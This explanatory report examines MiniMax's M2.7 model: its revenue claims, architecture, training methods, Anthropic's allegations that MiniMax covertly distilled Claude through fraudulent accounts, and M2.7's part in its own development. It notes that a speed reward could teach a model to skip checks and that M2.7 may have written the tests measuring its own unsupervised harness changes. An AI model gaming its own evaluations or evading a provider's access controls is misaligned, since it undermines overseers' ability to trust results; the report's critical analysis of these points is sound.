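# MiniMax's M2.7 model and the doubling of its recurring revenue in spring 2026

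## MiniMax and its business before M2.7

MiniMax is a Shanghai company that develops AI models and sells access to them, both through its own apps and to other businesses. On 28 May 2026 it said that its annualized recurring revenue (ARR) had more than doubled in two months and that it had over one million enterprise and developer customers, according to Jiemian's *MiniMax says enterprise client base has grown fivefold in six months* (2026). The company had disclosed ARR of $150 million for February, so doubling from that figure would bring it to at least $300 million. The statement needs checking because ARR is a sales rate that a company calculates itself, and because MiniMax signed an agreement a day later that began its preparations for a second share listing, in mainland China, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

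ARR, also called run rate, is a company's revenue over a short recent period scaled up to a year. A shop that takes $1,000 in a week has a run rate of about $52,000, whether or not it stays open all year. If the same shop was taking only $400 a week a few months ago, its recorded revenue for the year so far will be far lower than the run rate suggests, even though both figures are correct.

Recognised revenue is what a company records for a period under accounting rules as it delivers what customers have paid for. In August, when MiniMax gave a newer and higher ARR, 第一财经 (Yicai) warned readers about the difference between ARR and recognised revenue in *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026).

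### What the company sells

Yan Junjie and Yun Yeyi founded MiniMax after working at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, where Yan spent more than six years and rose to vice president and Yun was head of strategy. Yan is MiniMax's chairman and chief executive, and Yun is president and oversees products and sales. The company incorporated in the Cayman Islands in June 2021 but began operating in January 2022, so accounts of its founding date differ slightly. It is small for its market value, with 415 full-time employees at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

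MiniMax started with consumer products. According to Turing Post (2026), its founders told early investors that they would sell to the public first, at a time when most Chinese AI start-ups were seeking contracts with businesses. Talkie, released in June 2023, lets people chat with AI characters, and Xingye followed that September. Hailuo AI makes videos from written descriptions. MiniMax reports the income from these and its other apps as "AI-native products". Most of it comes from subscriptions and in-app credits, and some comes from advertising.

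The other line of revenue is "Open Platform and other AI-based enterprise services". Customers pay to use MiniMax's models in their own software, which sends requests through an API, an interface between programs. MiniMax charges by the token, the unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads and writes. It signed its first API customer in May 2023. This line also includes larger custom deals, in which MiniMax reserves computing capacity for some enterprise customers and licenses its models to others, who run them on their own systems.

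The two lines are often called segments, but MiniMax treats itself as a single business unit in its accounts, and the split only divides up revenue.

MiniMax recognises revenue from each kind of sale at a different time. A member who pays $120 in advance for a year of an app adds $10 a month to recognised revenue. An API customer's spending counts when the customer uses the tokens, and the two sides settle the amount at the end of each month. Made-to-order work usually counts on the day the customer accepts it. The word "recurring" in ARR fits subscriptions, which renew unless someone cancels them, better than sales by the token, because those customers can spend nothing the next month without cancelling anything.

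Since January 2025, MiniMax has also released several of its language models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters set during training. The licence determines what people may do with them. Turing Post quotes Yan regretting that the company had not done this from the first day. Use of a MiniMax model does not necessarily bring in revenue, because a company with its own chips can run an open-weight model without paying MiniMax for the computing.

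### The Hong Kong listing

MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. It sold 29.2 million shares, up from a planned 25.4 million or so, at HK$165 each, the top of its price range. The sale raised HK$4.82 billion, or about $619 million, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO* (2026). The company said it would spend most of the net proceeds on research and development over five years. Its earlier backers included the e-commerce group Alibaba, the game developer miHoYo and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, according to Liu's *MiniMax’s Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles* (2026). Alibaba also rents some computing power to MiniMax.

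The shares closed at HK$345 on their first day of trading, more than double the offer price, and at HK$752.50 on 2 March, the day MiniMax published its 2025 results. The March price valued the company at HK$236 billion, or nearly $30 billion, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). This was about 380 times its 2025 revenue. At that multiple, investors were paying for growth they expected, which is why a statement that sales had doubled in two months mattered so much.

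### The 2025 accounts

Revenue for 2025 was $79.0 million, up 159% on the year before. The annual report gives these figures, in millions of US dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30.5 | 79.0 |
| AI-native products | 21.8 | 53.1 |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | 8.7 | 26.0 |
| Cost of sales | 26.8 | 59.0 |
| Gross profit | 3.7 | 20.1 |
| Gross margin | 12.2% | 25.4% |
| Research and development | 189.0 | 252.8 |
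| Selling and distribution | 87.0 | 51.9 |
| Net loss | 465.2 | 1,871.6 |
| Adjusted net loss | 244.2 | 250.9 |

Consumer apps still brought in two-thirds of revenue. Open Platform revenue grew faster, by 198% compared with 143% for the apps, but from a low base, and it averaged only about $2.2 million a month over the year. About 73% of total revenue came from outside mainland China. One customer, which MiniMax does not name, accounted for 12.5% of the total, or nearly $10 million. In 2024, the largest customer's share was 30.9%.

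Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. A margin of 25.4% means that about $75 of every $100 customers paid went toward serving them. According to MiniMax's listing document, more than 90% of its cost of sales came from inference, the computing needed to run finished models and answer requests.

The margin excludes the cost of developing the models, which MiniMax books under research and development and which is much larger than the costs the margin includes. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent the equivalent of 266.5% of its revenue on renting cloud computing for training, down from 530% a year earlier.

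About 85% of MiniMax's $1.87 billion net loss, on sales of $79 million, is an accounting effect. Before the listing, its outside investors held convertible redeemable preferred shares. Holders can convert these into ordinary shares and, in some circumstances, ask for their money back. Accounting rules therefore required MiniMax to record the shares as a debt and restate that debt at the shares' current value on each reporting date. Any increase counted as a loss, so MiniMax's reported loss grew as investors valued the company more highly.

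Investors valued MiniMax more highly as the year went on. They paid $12.28 a share in the funding round agreed in December 2024 and $15.14 in the August 2025 round, and the January listing price works out at about $21. In its results release, MiniMax (2026) reported that its preferred-share debt rose from $1.58 billion to $3.60 billion over 2025. Part of the increase came from new shares sold during the year, but most came from revaluation, which also produced nearly all of the $1.59 billion recorded as a fair value loss on financial liabilities. That loss did not involve any cash leaving the company, and this kind of loss does not continue into later years because the preferred shares became ordinary shares when MiniMax listed, turning the debt into equity.

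The adjusted net loss of $250.9 million is the better guide to what the business consumed, though MiniMax chooses what to exclude from it. Besides the revaluation, the company excludes $6.9 million of listing costs and $24.0 million of pay in shares and options. Excluding the listing costs is reasonable because they will not recur every year. Pay in shares and options, however, is a regular cost, and existing shareholders bear it because their share of the company shrinks. Including it raises the loss to about $275 million. Both figures are more than three times MiniMax's revenue.

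MiniMax was in no danger of running out of money. Even without the proceeds of its listing, it held $1.05 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of 2025, about four times its adjusted loss for the year.

### The M2 models and the February run rate

MiniMax released M2, the first model in the M2 series, in October 2025, followed by M2.1 before the end of the year, M2.5 on 12 February 2026 and M2.7 on 18 March. M2.5 came 108 days after M2, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax’s ARR tops USD 150 million* (2026), and M2.7 came 34 days after M2.5. Because the releases were so close together, it is hard to tell which model brought in which customers.

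MiniMax built the series for programming, using software tools and searching for information, which are the skills an agent needs. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and responding to the results. Agents matter to a company that charges by the token because they use so many tokens. An agent fixing a bug may read dozens of files and run the tests several times, while a person chatting types a few lines.

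Price was a large part of MiniMax's pitch for M2.5. The company said that the model cost one dollar an hour to run while continuously generating 100 tokens a second, and that $10,000 would therefore keep four agents running for a year. But four agents running all year come to 35,040 hours, which would cost about $35,000 at that rate. MiniMax must have based the $10,000 figure on a slower or cheaper setting. The model was cheap on either figure, but the inconsistency is a reason to check the company's calculations.

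MiniMax said average daily token consumption for its M2 series in February was more than six times the December level, and more than ten times for customers on its Coding Plan. Revenue grew much more slowly. On the 2 March results call, management said ARR had passed $150 million in February, or about $12.5 million a month. Recognised revenue averaged $6.6 million a month over 2025, but the second half of that year is a closer comparison. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $30.4 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves $48.6 million for the second half, or $8.1 million a month.

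By the company's own measure, it was selling in February at about one and a half times its average rate for the previous six months. This is quite believable for a business that had more than doubled its revenue in a year, though KrASIA's account of the call does not specify which sales MiniMax counted or over how many days. The increase was much smaller than the sixfold rise in tokens. That must be partly because most revenue still came from consumer apps such as Hailuo AI, where what people pay has little to do with how much text the M2 models process. MiniMax had reached the $150 million rate before M2.7 went on sale.

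## How M2.7 is built and trained

M2.7 is a language model, a network that reads a text and repeatedly predicts the next token until it has written an answer. MiniMax described how it made the model in a technical report published in May, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The report's figures for size and pre-training are for M2, the first model in the series. MiniMax treats M2.7 as a later checkpoint, meaning the same network after further training, and does not list separately what it added between M2.5 and M2.7. Most of the account below therefore describes how the whole series was made, and nearly all of it relies on MiniMax's own statements.

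### A mixture of 256 experts

M2 has 229.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but only 9.8 billion of them, or 4.3%, are active for any one token. It therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. But the next token may use any of the other parameters, so whoever runs the model has to keep all 229.9 billion in memory, which takes about 230 gigabytes (GB) even at one byte each.

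The network has 62 layers, and each token passes through them as a list of 3,072 numbers. Each layer updates the list in two steps. Attention first mixes in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward step, which holds most of the parameters, then processes each token separately. MiniMax split this step in every layer into 256 small networks, called experts. A router scores all 256 for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The name "expert" is a little misleading, since each one's role develops during training and need not match any subject a person would recognise.

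Eight of 256 experts is 3.1%, which is lower than the 4.3% above because the attention step uses all its parameters on every token. The published totals imply that about 2.7 billion parameters are always active and that the chosen experts supply the other 7.1 billion.

Many earlier models of this type scored their experts with a softmax function, which divides a fixed total of 1 among them. If two experts suit a token equally well, neither can score above 0.5. MiniMax used a sigmoid function, which gives each expert its own score between 0 and 1, so both can score 0.9. It also gave each expert a bias, a number adjusted during training that raises or lowers the expert's score. The biases help spread tokens evenly among the experts. When tokens are spread unevenly, popular experts become bottlenecks while the chips holding unpopular ones sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a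 penalty for uneven use to the training objective, and MiniMax says the biases let it reduce that penalty greatly.

The company tested its preference for many small experts in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a design and keeps the rest the same. It trained two models with 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, on 500 billion tokens each. One had 32 experts and used two per token. The other had 128 smaller experts and used eight, the same share. The second model could combine its experts far more flexibly, because there are about 1.4 trillion ways to pick eight experts from 128 and only 496 ways to pick two from 32. It scored 24.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 19.6 for the first, and 32.5 against 29.7 on the HumanEval programming test. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gain was only 0.4 points. These results support the choice, but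 both models were less than a tenth of M2's size, so the experiment doesn't measure how much it helped M2 itself.

### Why MiniMax kept full attention

In full attention, the model compares each token with every token before it. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many. Agents build up long texts quickly because every file they open and every tool result they receive adds to the text. M2's context window, the most text it can take in at once, is 192K tokens. At that length, a more efficient form of attention would save a lot of computation.

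MiniMax had already tried one. Its earlier model MiniMax-Text-01 mixed full attention with Lightning Attention, a variant designed to be cheaper on long texts. The mixture seemed to match full attention on standard tests, but at a larger scale it did clearly worse on questions that require linking several pieces of information. For M2, the company experimented with sliding windows, in which part of the attention covers only the most recent stretch of text. It continued pre-training several such variants on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives these scores for one comparison:

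| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, common words, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several look-ups, 128K tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translating from a rare language using a grammar book | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translating into that language | 44.8 | 27.2 |

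In the common-words test, a model must find the most frequent words in a long list, which it cannot do well if it loses track of the early part. Using sliding windows did not lower the score at 32K tokens, but lowered it by 18 points at 128K. Someone who had looked only at MMLU and MATH would have concluded that sliding windows save compute without hurting performance.

After MiniMax fine-tuned both versions, the results were more mixed. The sliding-window model scored 50.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 54.7 for the other version. It also scored lower on a simulated telecom help desk (21.0 compared with 32.5), but higher on a simulated shop's help desk (67.5 compared with 62.3). MiniMax attributes the losses mainly to tasks longer than 32K tokens.

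This is good evidence that the variants MiniMax tried would have hurt a model meant for long agent work, but weaker evidence about sliding windows in general. MiniMax appears to have converted partly trained models to the new design, and a model that had used it from the start might have adapted better. MiniMax also had practical reasons to keep full attention. The software for more efficient attention is less mature, and some of it cannot easily reuse stored work when many requests begin with the same text. MiniMax still expects to need something more efficient than full attention as contexts grow.

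Full attention takes up memory as well as computing time. To avoid redoing its work for every new token, the server stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token in each layer: a key, against which the model matches later tokens, and a value, the information it passes on when they match. M2 runs 48 attention calculations, or heads, side by side in each layer, but they share eight sets of keys and values. MiniMax does not give the length of each list. A length of 128 is common, and it would also account for the 2.7 billion parameters that are always at work. At two bytes per number, the storage for one token is then:

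62 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 253,952 bytes, or about 254 kilobytes.

At that rate, a single agent's session with a full context of 192K tokens takes about 50 GB. That would fill most of the memory of an 80 GB chip before counting the model itself. If each of the 48 heads had its own keys and values, the session would take about 300 GB. Storing the numbers at lower precision would reduce the memory needed.

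### Writing several tokens at once

A language model normally produces one token per pass through the network. Each pass is slow mostly because the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory, so checking several tokens in a pass takes little longer than producing one. M2 uses this for multi-token prediction, in which three small add-on modules draft the next three tokens and the main model then checks them in a single pass.

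Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France" and the modules draft "is", "Paris" and "and". The main model keeps the first two but replaces "and" with a full stop, so one pass produces three tokens. A bad draft wastes a little computation but does not make the answer worse, because the main model decides every token. MiniMax gives no figure for the time saved, which depends on how often the drafts match the main model's choices.

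The company trained a single module for most of pre-training and later expanded to three. It copied the new modules' starting weights from the main model, because modules that started from random weights learned more slowly and temporarily damaged the main model. Training a network to predict further ahead can also improve the network itself. In the small-model ablation, adding one module raised the MATH score from 19.6 to 21.3, though MMLU fell by 0.1.

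### Pre-training

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text by processing a very large amount of it. MiniMax used 29.2 trillion tokens, with 19.9 trillion in the main phase and 9.3 trillion in a second phase that added better material and extended the context from 8K tokens to 32K, then 192K. The long examples were book-length sequences of concatenated code, long PDF documents and groups of documents on related themes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Training would have taken about 23 times as many if the model used all 229.9 billion parameters for every token.

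The text came from web pages, academic papers, books, code and sets of questions and answers. MiniMax included much more code, mathematics and science than a random sample would have, and it used other models to score documents for quality. It does not name the datasets, so outsiders cannot check their contents, including whether any test questions were among them.

### Turning real work into exercises

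After pre-training, a model can continue a text but is poor at carrying out a job. MiniMax next fine-tuned its model on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Both stages need many tasks and a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Much of *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes how the company created these tasks and the means of judging attempts.

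For programming, MiniMax started from pull requests on GitHub, the site where developers share code. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, and a good one comes with a description of the problem, the new code and tests that show whether it works. MiniMax collected accepted pull requests from public repositories with permissive licences. An agent then built a working copy of each project in a sealed environment, correcting its build instructions each time they failed. This was hardest for languages such as Java, Go, Rust and C++, where the code has to be compiled with the right versions of many tools.

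The tests determine the reward. For example, a calendar program might crash on 29 February. One test covers that date and passes only after the developer's fix, while another 40 cover the rest of the program and pass both before and after. A model attempting the same repair has to make the failing test pass without breaking any of the 40, which stops it from fixing one bug by creating another. For new features, MiniMax used the tests that came with the feature. For changes meant to make a program faster, it looked for tests that showed a large, stable difference in speed.

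Real pull requests often have vague descriptions, or tests that check for something the description doesn't mention. MiniMax had a model compare the description with the tests and fill in what was missing. MiniMax also made several exercises from one request by planting extra bugs, merging neighbouring changes into a longer job, or changing the task to writing a test that would have caught the bug. The collection covers more than ten programming languages.

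There are no ready-made tests for building an app from scratch. MiniMax's engineers wrote templates for requests, a model expanded them into thousands of variations on frameworks and features, and another agent judged the finished apps by using them. The agent first checked that the app installed and started, and rejected it immediately if not. It then clicked the buttons, filled in the forms and tried to complete the main tasks, and finally assessed the layout and colours. The engineers also wrote instructions to correct bad habits, such as the early models' overuse of stock gradient backgrounds. MiniMax showed the model these instructions while it produced examples, then deleted parts of them before training on the results, so that the model would learn to behave that way without being told.

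MiniMax also built exercises from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. It turned suitable threads into command-line tasks with automatic tests, removed hints such as file paths, and favoured versions that models often failed.

The fourth large group covers office work: web research, reports, spreadsheets and slides. For research questions, MiniMax replaced names with indirect descriptions until weak agents could no longer find the answer, and it accepted an attempt only if the model had retrieved the evidence. For finance, it ran real data tools first and then wrote questions that their output answered. It graded spreadsheets by recalculating the formulas and comparing the cells with a correct workbook.

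For general office work, MiniMax started with usable tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional assignments, and generated a much larger set from them. It also reports M2.7's score on a version of GDPval. That score is a poor guide to office work in general, because a model trained on a benchmark's tasks, or on similar ones, can be expected to do better on that benchmark than on unfamiliar work of the same difficulty.

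### Reasoning between steps

The fine-tuning examples also taught the model what MiniMax calls interleaved thinking. The model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and reasons again, and all its earlier reasoning stays in its input.

Suppose an agent has narrowed a bug down to one of two files, and it opens the first and finds nothing wrong. If the harness, the software around the model, has kept the model's earlier reasoning, the model can go straight to the second file. If the harness has deleted that reasoning to save space, the record shows only that the model opened a file, and the model has to work out again why. Over the course of a hundred steps, it may repeat work or overlook a constraint it noticed early on.

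MiniMax says keeping old reasoning improved results across its agent benchmarks, most of all in web research and software engineering, but it does not publish the scores. The method makes each request longer. It also makes the model somewhat dependent on its harness, because a customer whose software strips out old reasoning will get a weaker agent.

### Reinforcement learning with CISPO

During reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each task, and the difficulty is deciding how far to adjust it after each batch. MiniMax uses a method of its own, Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO), which it introduced in 2025 with an earlier model, M1. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

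$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\mathrm{sg}(\hat r_{i,t})\,\hat A_{i,t}\,\log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\right]$$

where

$$\hat r_{i,t}=\min(\rho_{i,t},\;1+\epsilon)$$

Here $q$ is the task, $G$ is the number of attempts at it, $o_i$ is the $i$-th attempt, and $o_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of that attempt. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the current model gives that token, divided by the probability the model gave it when it made the attempt. The first formula is easiest to read from the right.

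The term $\log \pi_\theta$ is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to a token, given the text before it. Raising this term makes the model more likely to write that token after the same text.

Training makes a token more likely when its advantage, $\hat A$, is positive and less likely when it is negative. The advantage is the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end of the attempt, minus a baseline, which is roughly the expected result. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 for a badly formed tool call at step 3 and earns 1 at the end for passing the tests, and the baseline is 0.6. Steps 1 to 3 have an advantage of 0.3, and all later steps have 0.4. The penalty doesn't count against the later steps because they could not have caused the mistake.

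The weight $\hat r$ corrects for stale data. By the time training uses an attempt, the model has usually changed a little since making it. If the older version gave a token a probability of 10% and the current one gives it 15%, the token should count 1.5 times as much, because the current model would write it 1.5 times as often. Large ratios make training erratic, so the second formula caps them at 1 + ε. With a ceiling of 1.2, this token would count 1.2 times as much. MiniMax does not publish its ceiling. Its version of the formula also has a floor of zero, which is omitted here because a ratio of two probabilities is never negative.

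The letters "sg" stand for stop-gradient, which means that the training software treats the weight as a fixed number and adjusts the model only through the logarithm. In CISPO, a token that has moved past the limit therefore still counts in the update, at the capped weight, whereas in PPO, an older and widely used method, it can drop out.

The fraction at the front divides by the total number of tokens in all the attempts, so every token has equal weight. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many tasks.

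### What the model earns points for

An agent's attempt can run to 192K tokens and thousands of actions. A single mark at the end says little about which of those actions helped, so MiniMax adds up three rewards:

$$r_t=\alpha\, r_t^{\mathrm{process}}+\beta\, r_t^{\mathrm{speed}}+r_t^{\mathrm{perf}}$$

The performance reward is for getting the task right, for example by passing the tests. Under the process reward, the model loses points for switching between languages or garbling a tool call and gains them for well-structured reasoning. The speed reward is higher the less time an attempt takes relative to a reference time. An agent that needs three web searches can run them one after another in 60 seconds or all together in 20, and the speed reward trains it to run them together.

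The weights α and β set how much conduct and speed count relative to success. MiniMax does not give their values. If speed counted for too much, the model could score higher by skipping a check it should make.

MiniMax trains the model on reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks at the same time. When it trained on one kind of task after another, the model lost some of what it had learned earlier as it improved on the new kind. Early stages focus more on reasoning and general tasks, and later stages focus more on long, difficult agent tasks.

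### Forge, the training system

MiniMax built a system called Forge to run this training. One part runs the agents, another runs and updates the model, and a layer between them passes requests back and forth and stores the finished attempts. The agents send requests to the model much as a customer's software would. MiniMax can therefore train the model inside someone else's harness without seeing or changing the harness's code, and it says it has done so with hundreds of harnesses. This is commercially useful because customers bring their own harnesses.

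Some attempts finish in seconds and others take hours, so the trainer needs a rule for which to use first. In a queue of ten tasks, for example, the first might need two hours and the rest a few minutes each. If the trainer keeps the original order, it can't use the nine finished attempts until the first is done. If it uses whatever is ready, it trains on the nine quick tasks now and the slow one much later. Over a long run, the early batches would fill up with easy tasks and the later ones with hard tasks, which MiniMax found made training unstable.

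Forge uses a window that covers part of the queue, for instance 30% of it, or three tasks out of ten. The trainer can take tasks 2 and 3 as soon as they finish. Even if task 4 is ready, it has to wait until the trainer has taken task 1. The window then moves on to tasks 4, 5 and 6. Some waiting remains, but the mix of easy and hard tasks stays close to the original.

Forge also saves computation when many attempts begin with the same text. It merges them into a tree, processes the shared part once and then processes each branch. The result is the same as processing each attempt separately, because the model's calculations for a token depend only on the tokens before it. If 50 attempts share their first 100,000 tokens and each adds 2,000 of its own, Forge processes 100,000 + 50 × 2,000 tokens, or 0.2 million. That is about 25 times fewer than the 50 × 102,000 tokens, or 5.1 million, in the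 separate attempts. MiniMax reports speed-ups of as much as 40 times, which must come from batches with even more text in common.

Forge also keeps training the drafting modules with the main model. Otherwise their predictions would get worse as the model changed, and generating attempts would take longer. By the time of M2.7, the model itself was helping the company's researchers run and debug these experiments.

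### The teacher models and Anthropic's allegations

MiniMax writes in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* that it distilled its worked examples for web research, office work, finance and slides from "a rotating set of strong teacher models". Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually a stronger one. For slides, MiniMax preferred teachers whose work had the look it wanted. It doesn't name the teachers, so they could be its own models, open-weight models from other companies, or commercial ones such as Anthropic's Claude. MiniMax doesn't say that it used teacher models for the programming exercises.

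Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic forbids unauthorised use of Claude for it and does not sell access to Claude in China. On 23 February 2026, three and a half weeks before M2.7 came out, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of covertly distilling Claude. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had together made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and said that these focused on agentic coding and tool use, the skills for which MiniMax built the M2 series.

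Anthropic said it identified MiniMax from the requests' metadata and infrastructure, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. It said it also watched the campaign as it happened, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic's claims are specific, and it is the company best placed to see the traffic. But it competes with MiniMax, and it used the case to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution or the count.

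The February allegation is probably not about M2.7 directly. Anthropic did not name the model that MiniMax was training, but it said that it had followed the campaign through to the model's launch, and M2.7 was not yet out. M2.5, released on 12 February, would fit the timing, as might an earlier model. Because M2.7 belongs to the same series and followed M2.5 closely, MiniMax may well have reused examples or built on weights that the campaign had shaped, though no public evidence shows that it did. MiniMax has acknowledged distillation from unnamed teacher models for office and research tasks, but it remains unproven that Claude was among them or that Claude's output went into M2.7's programming skills.

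TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that none of the three laboratories had responded publicly or answered requests for comment when it published its article on the accusations. Lv and Zhang included no reply from MiniMax in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* either, but they noted that its shares were up 5.5% on the morning of 24 February, so investors do not seem to have been alarmed. When a later accusation was made against Moonshot's Kimi K3 model of July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to the summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This general denial does not address the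 13 million exchanges.

Anthropic made a second allegation against MiniMax in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It said that MiniMax had used a shell company with no visible connection to it to resell access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The service offered no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic inferred from this that MiniMax wanted to collect conversations from the service's users as training material. The inference is reasonable, though a reseller could also simply want the income. Anthropic gave no dates or volume for the service and named no model trained on its data, so the allegation doesn't link the service to M2.7 in particular.

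## What M2.7 did in its own development

MiniMax's researchers also used M2.7 in its own development. In its launch post of 18 March, MiniMax (2026) called it "our first model deeply participating in its own evolution". The company uses the term "self-evolution" for three quite different activities: M2.7 helped researchers run training experiments, rewrote a programming harness over more than 100 rounds, and entered 22 machine-learning competitions. Only the training experiments could change the weights of a MiniMax language model.

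### Running experiments for researchers

Reinforcement learning involves a lot of routine work, such as preparing data, starting runs, watching graphs and finding out why runs fail. MiniMax asked an internal version of M2.7 to build a harness for an agent that could take over some of this. M2.7 wrote all the code, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. The harness gives the agent a memory that lasts between sessions, a library of skills (written instructions for particular jobs), safety limits and tools for evaluating results.

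A researcher first discusses an idea with the agent. The agent looks up earlier research, keeps track of the experiment's specification, prepares the data and launches the run. It then reads the logs and analyses the measurements as they come in. If something looks wrong, it can debug the code, change the settings, run a quick test and submit the fix. For example, if the average reward fell to zero overnight because a tool had stopped responding, the agent might find and repair the fault within minutes, whereas a researcher would not have discovered it until morning.

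People set the goals, lead the planning and make the main decisions after reviewing the results. Between reviews, the agent can continue limited analysis on its own.

MiniMax says M2.7 can handle "30%-50% of the workflow" in the daily routine of its reinforcement-learning team. Its launch-day statement applied the figure only to "certain research and development scenarios", according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities*. VentureBeat reported the figure as 30% to 50% of M2.7's "own development workflow", a broader claim than MiniMax made, since it would also cover pre-training, data collection and all other development work.

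It also did not say what it had counted, which could be hours, steps or finished tasks. The choice can make a big difference. At Google, AI writes more than 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes involve very little human interaction, according to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview of AI self-improvement. An agent that reads 50 logs and leaves one hard decision to a person has done most of the steps, but perhaps not most of the difficult work.

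If the figure does refer to researchers' hours, the same team could run 1.4 to 2 times as many experiments. That would be valuable to a company with 415 employees, but it is an upper limit because it assumes that MiniMax has the computing power for the extra runs and that checking the agent's work takes no time. More experiments also don't necessarily produce a better model, and MiniMax has not published a comparison of results with and without the agent.

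### A hundred rounds on a programming harness

The same model can do better or worse at programming depending on its harness, and MiniMax told M2.7 to improve one of the company's internal harnesses. In each round, M2.7 studied failed attempts, planned a change, edited the harness's code, ran the tests and compared the scores. It then kept or reverted the change. It completed more than 100 rounds without a person directing the steps.

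Some of the improvements were to sampling settings, which control how the model picks each token from the probabilities it has calculated. Temperature sets how often it picks a less likely token. A presence penalty lowers the probability of any token that has already appeared, and a frequency penalty grows each time the token appears. These penalties discourage repetitive prose, but a strong penalty can harm code, which has to repeat variable names exactly. M2.7 searched systematically for the best combination of these settings.

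M2.7 also wrote more specific rules for the programming agent, such as looking for the same mistake in other files after fixing a bug. It added loop detection, which catches an agent that keeps repeating itself, for instance by running the same failing command. These are sensible changes that a good engineer might have made, but it is impressive that M2.7 found and tested them unsupervised.

MiniMax reports a 30% performance gain on internal evaluation sets. It has not published the tests or the starting score, and it doesn't say whether the gain is 30 percentage points or 30% of the starting score. A starting score of 40 would rise to 70 in the first case and 52 in the second. MiniMax also says that M2.7 was improving "a model's programming performance", so the model running in the harness may not have been M2.7.

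It is also unclear who wrote the tests. In the same passage, MiniMax says its harness builds evaluation sets for internal tasks. If those sets were used here, M2.7's side of the work included creating the tests that measured its own success.

### Twenty-two machine-learning competitions

MLE Bench Lite is a set of 22 past competitions that OpenAI collected from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. An agent receives the data, trains a model and submits its predictions. It earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the original human entrants. In these competitions, M2.7 was training other, much smaller models rather than itself.

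MiniMax gave M2.7 a single A30, a modest data-centre chip, and 24 hours for each of 22 competitions. After each round, M2.7 wrote a file of notes and criticised its own result, and it used the notes from all earlier rounds to plan the next one. MiniMax repeated the exercise three times, and M2.7 won medals in 66.6% of the competitions on average. In its best run, it won 15 medals, of which nine were gold, five silver and one bronze.

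One competition is worth 1/22 of the score, or 4.5 percentage points. Three runs offer 66 chances of a medal, so the average scores in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* can be turned back into medals:

| Model | Medal rate | Medals out of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7% | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2% | 47 |
| M2.7 | 66.6% | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.6% | 44 |
| M2.5 | 51.5% | 34 |

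GPT-5.4 won three more medals than M2.7 over three runs, or one more per run. M2.7's own results varied by about as much, since its three runs must have brought 15, 15 and 14 medals if none beat 15. The gap between the two models is too small to tell which is better. M2.7 won ten more medals than M2.5, or more than three per run, and this lead is much more likely to reflect a real improvement.

The launch post ranked M2.7 behind only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it left out Sonnet 4.6, which also did better than M2.7. With Sonnet 4.6 included, M2.7 tied with Gemini for fourth place.

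M2.7 could search the web during the competitions. Kaggle winners often publish their solutions, and MiniMax's description of the test includes no measure to keep the agent away from them. If the other models used the same tools, which MiniMax says was its general practice for agent tests, they would have had the same advantage. The comparison between models may therefore be fair even if the medal rates are too high.

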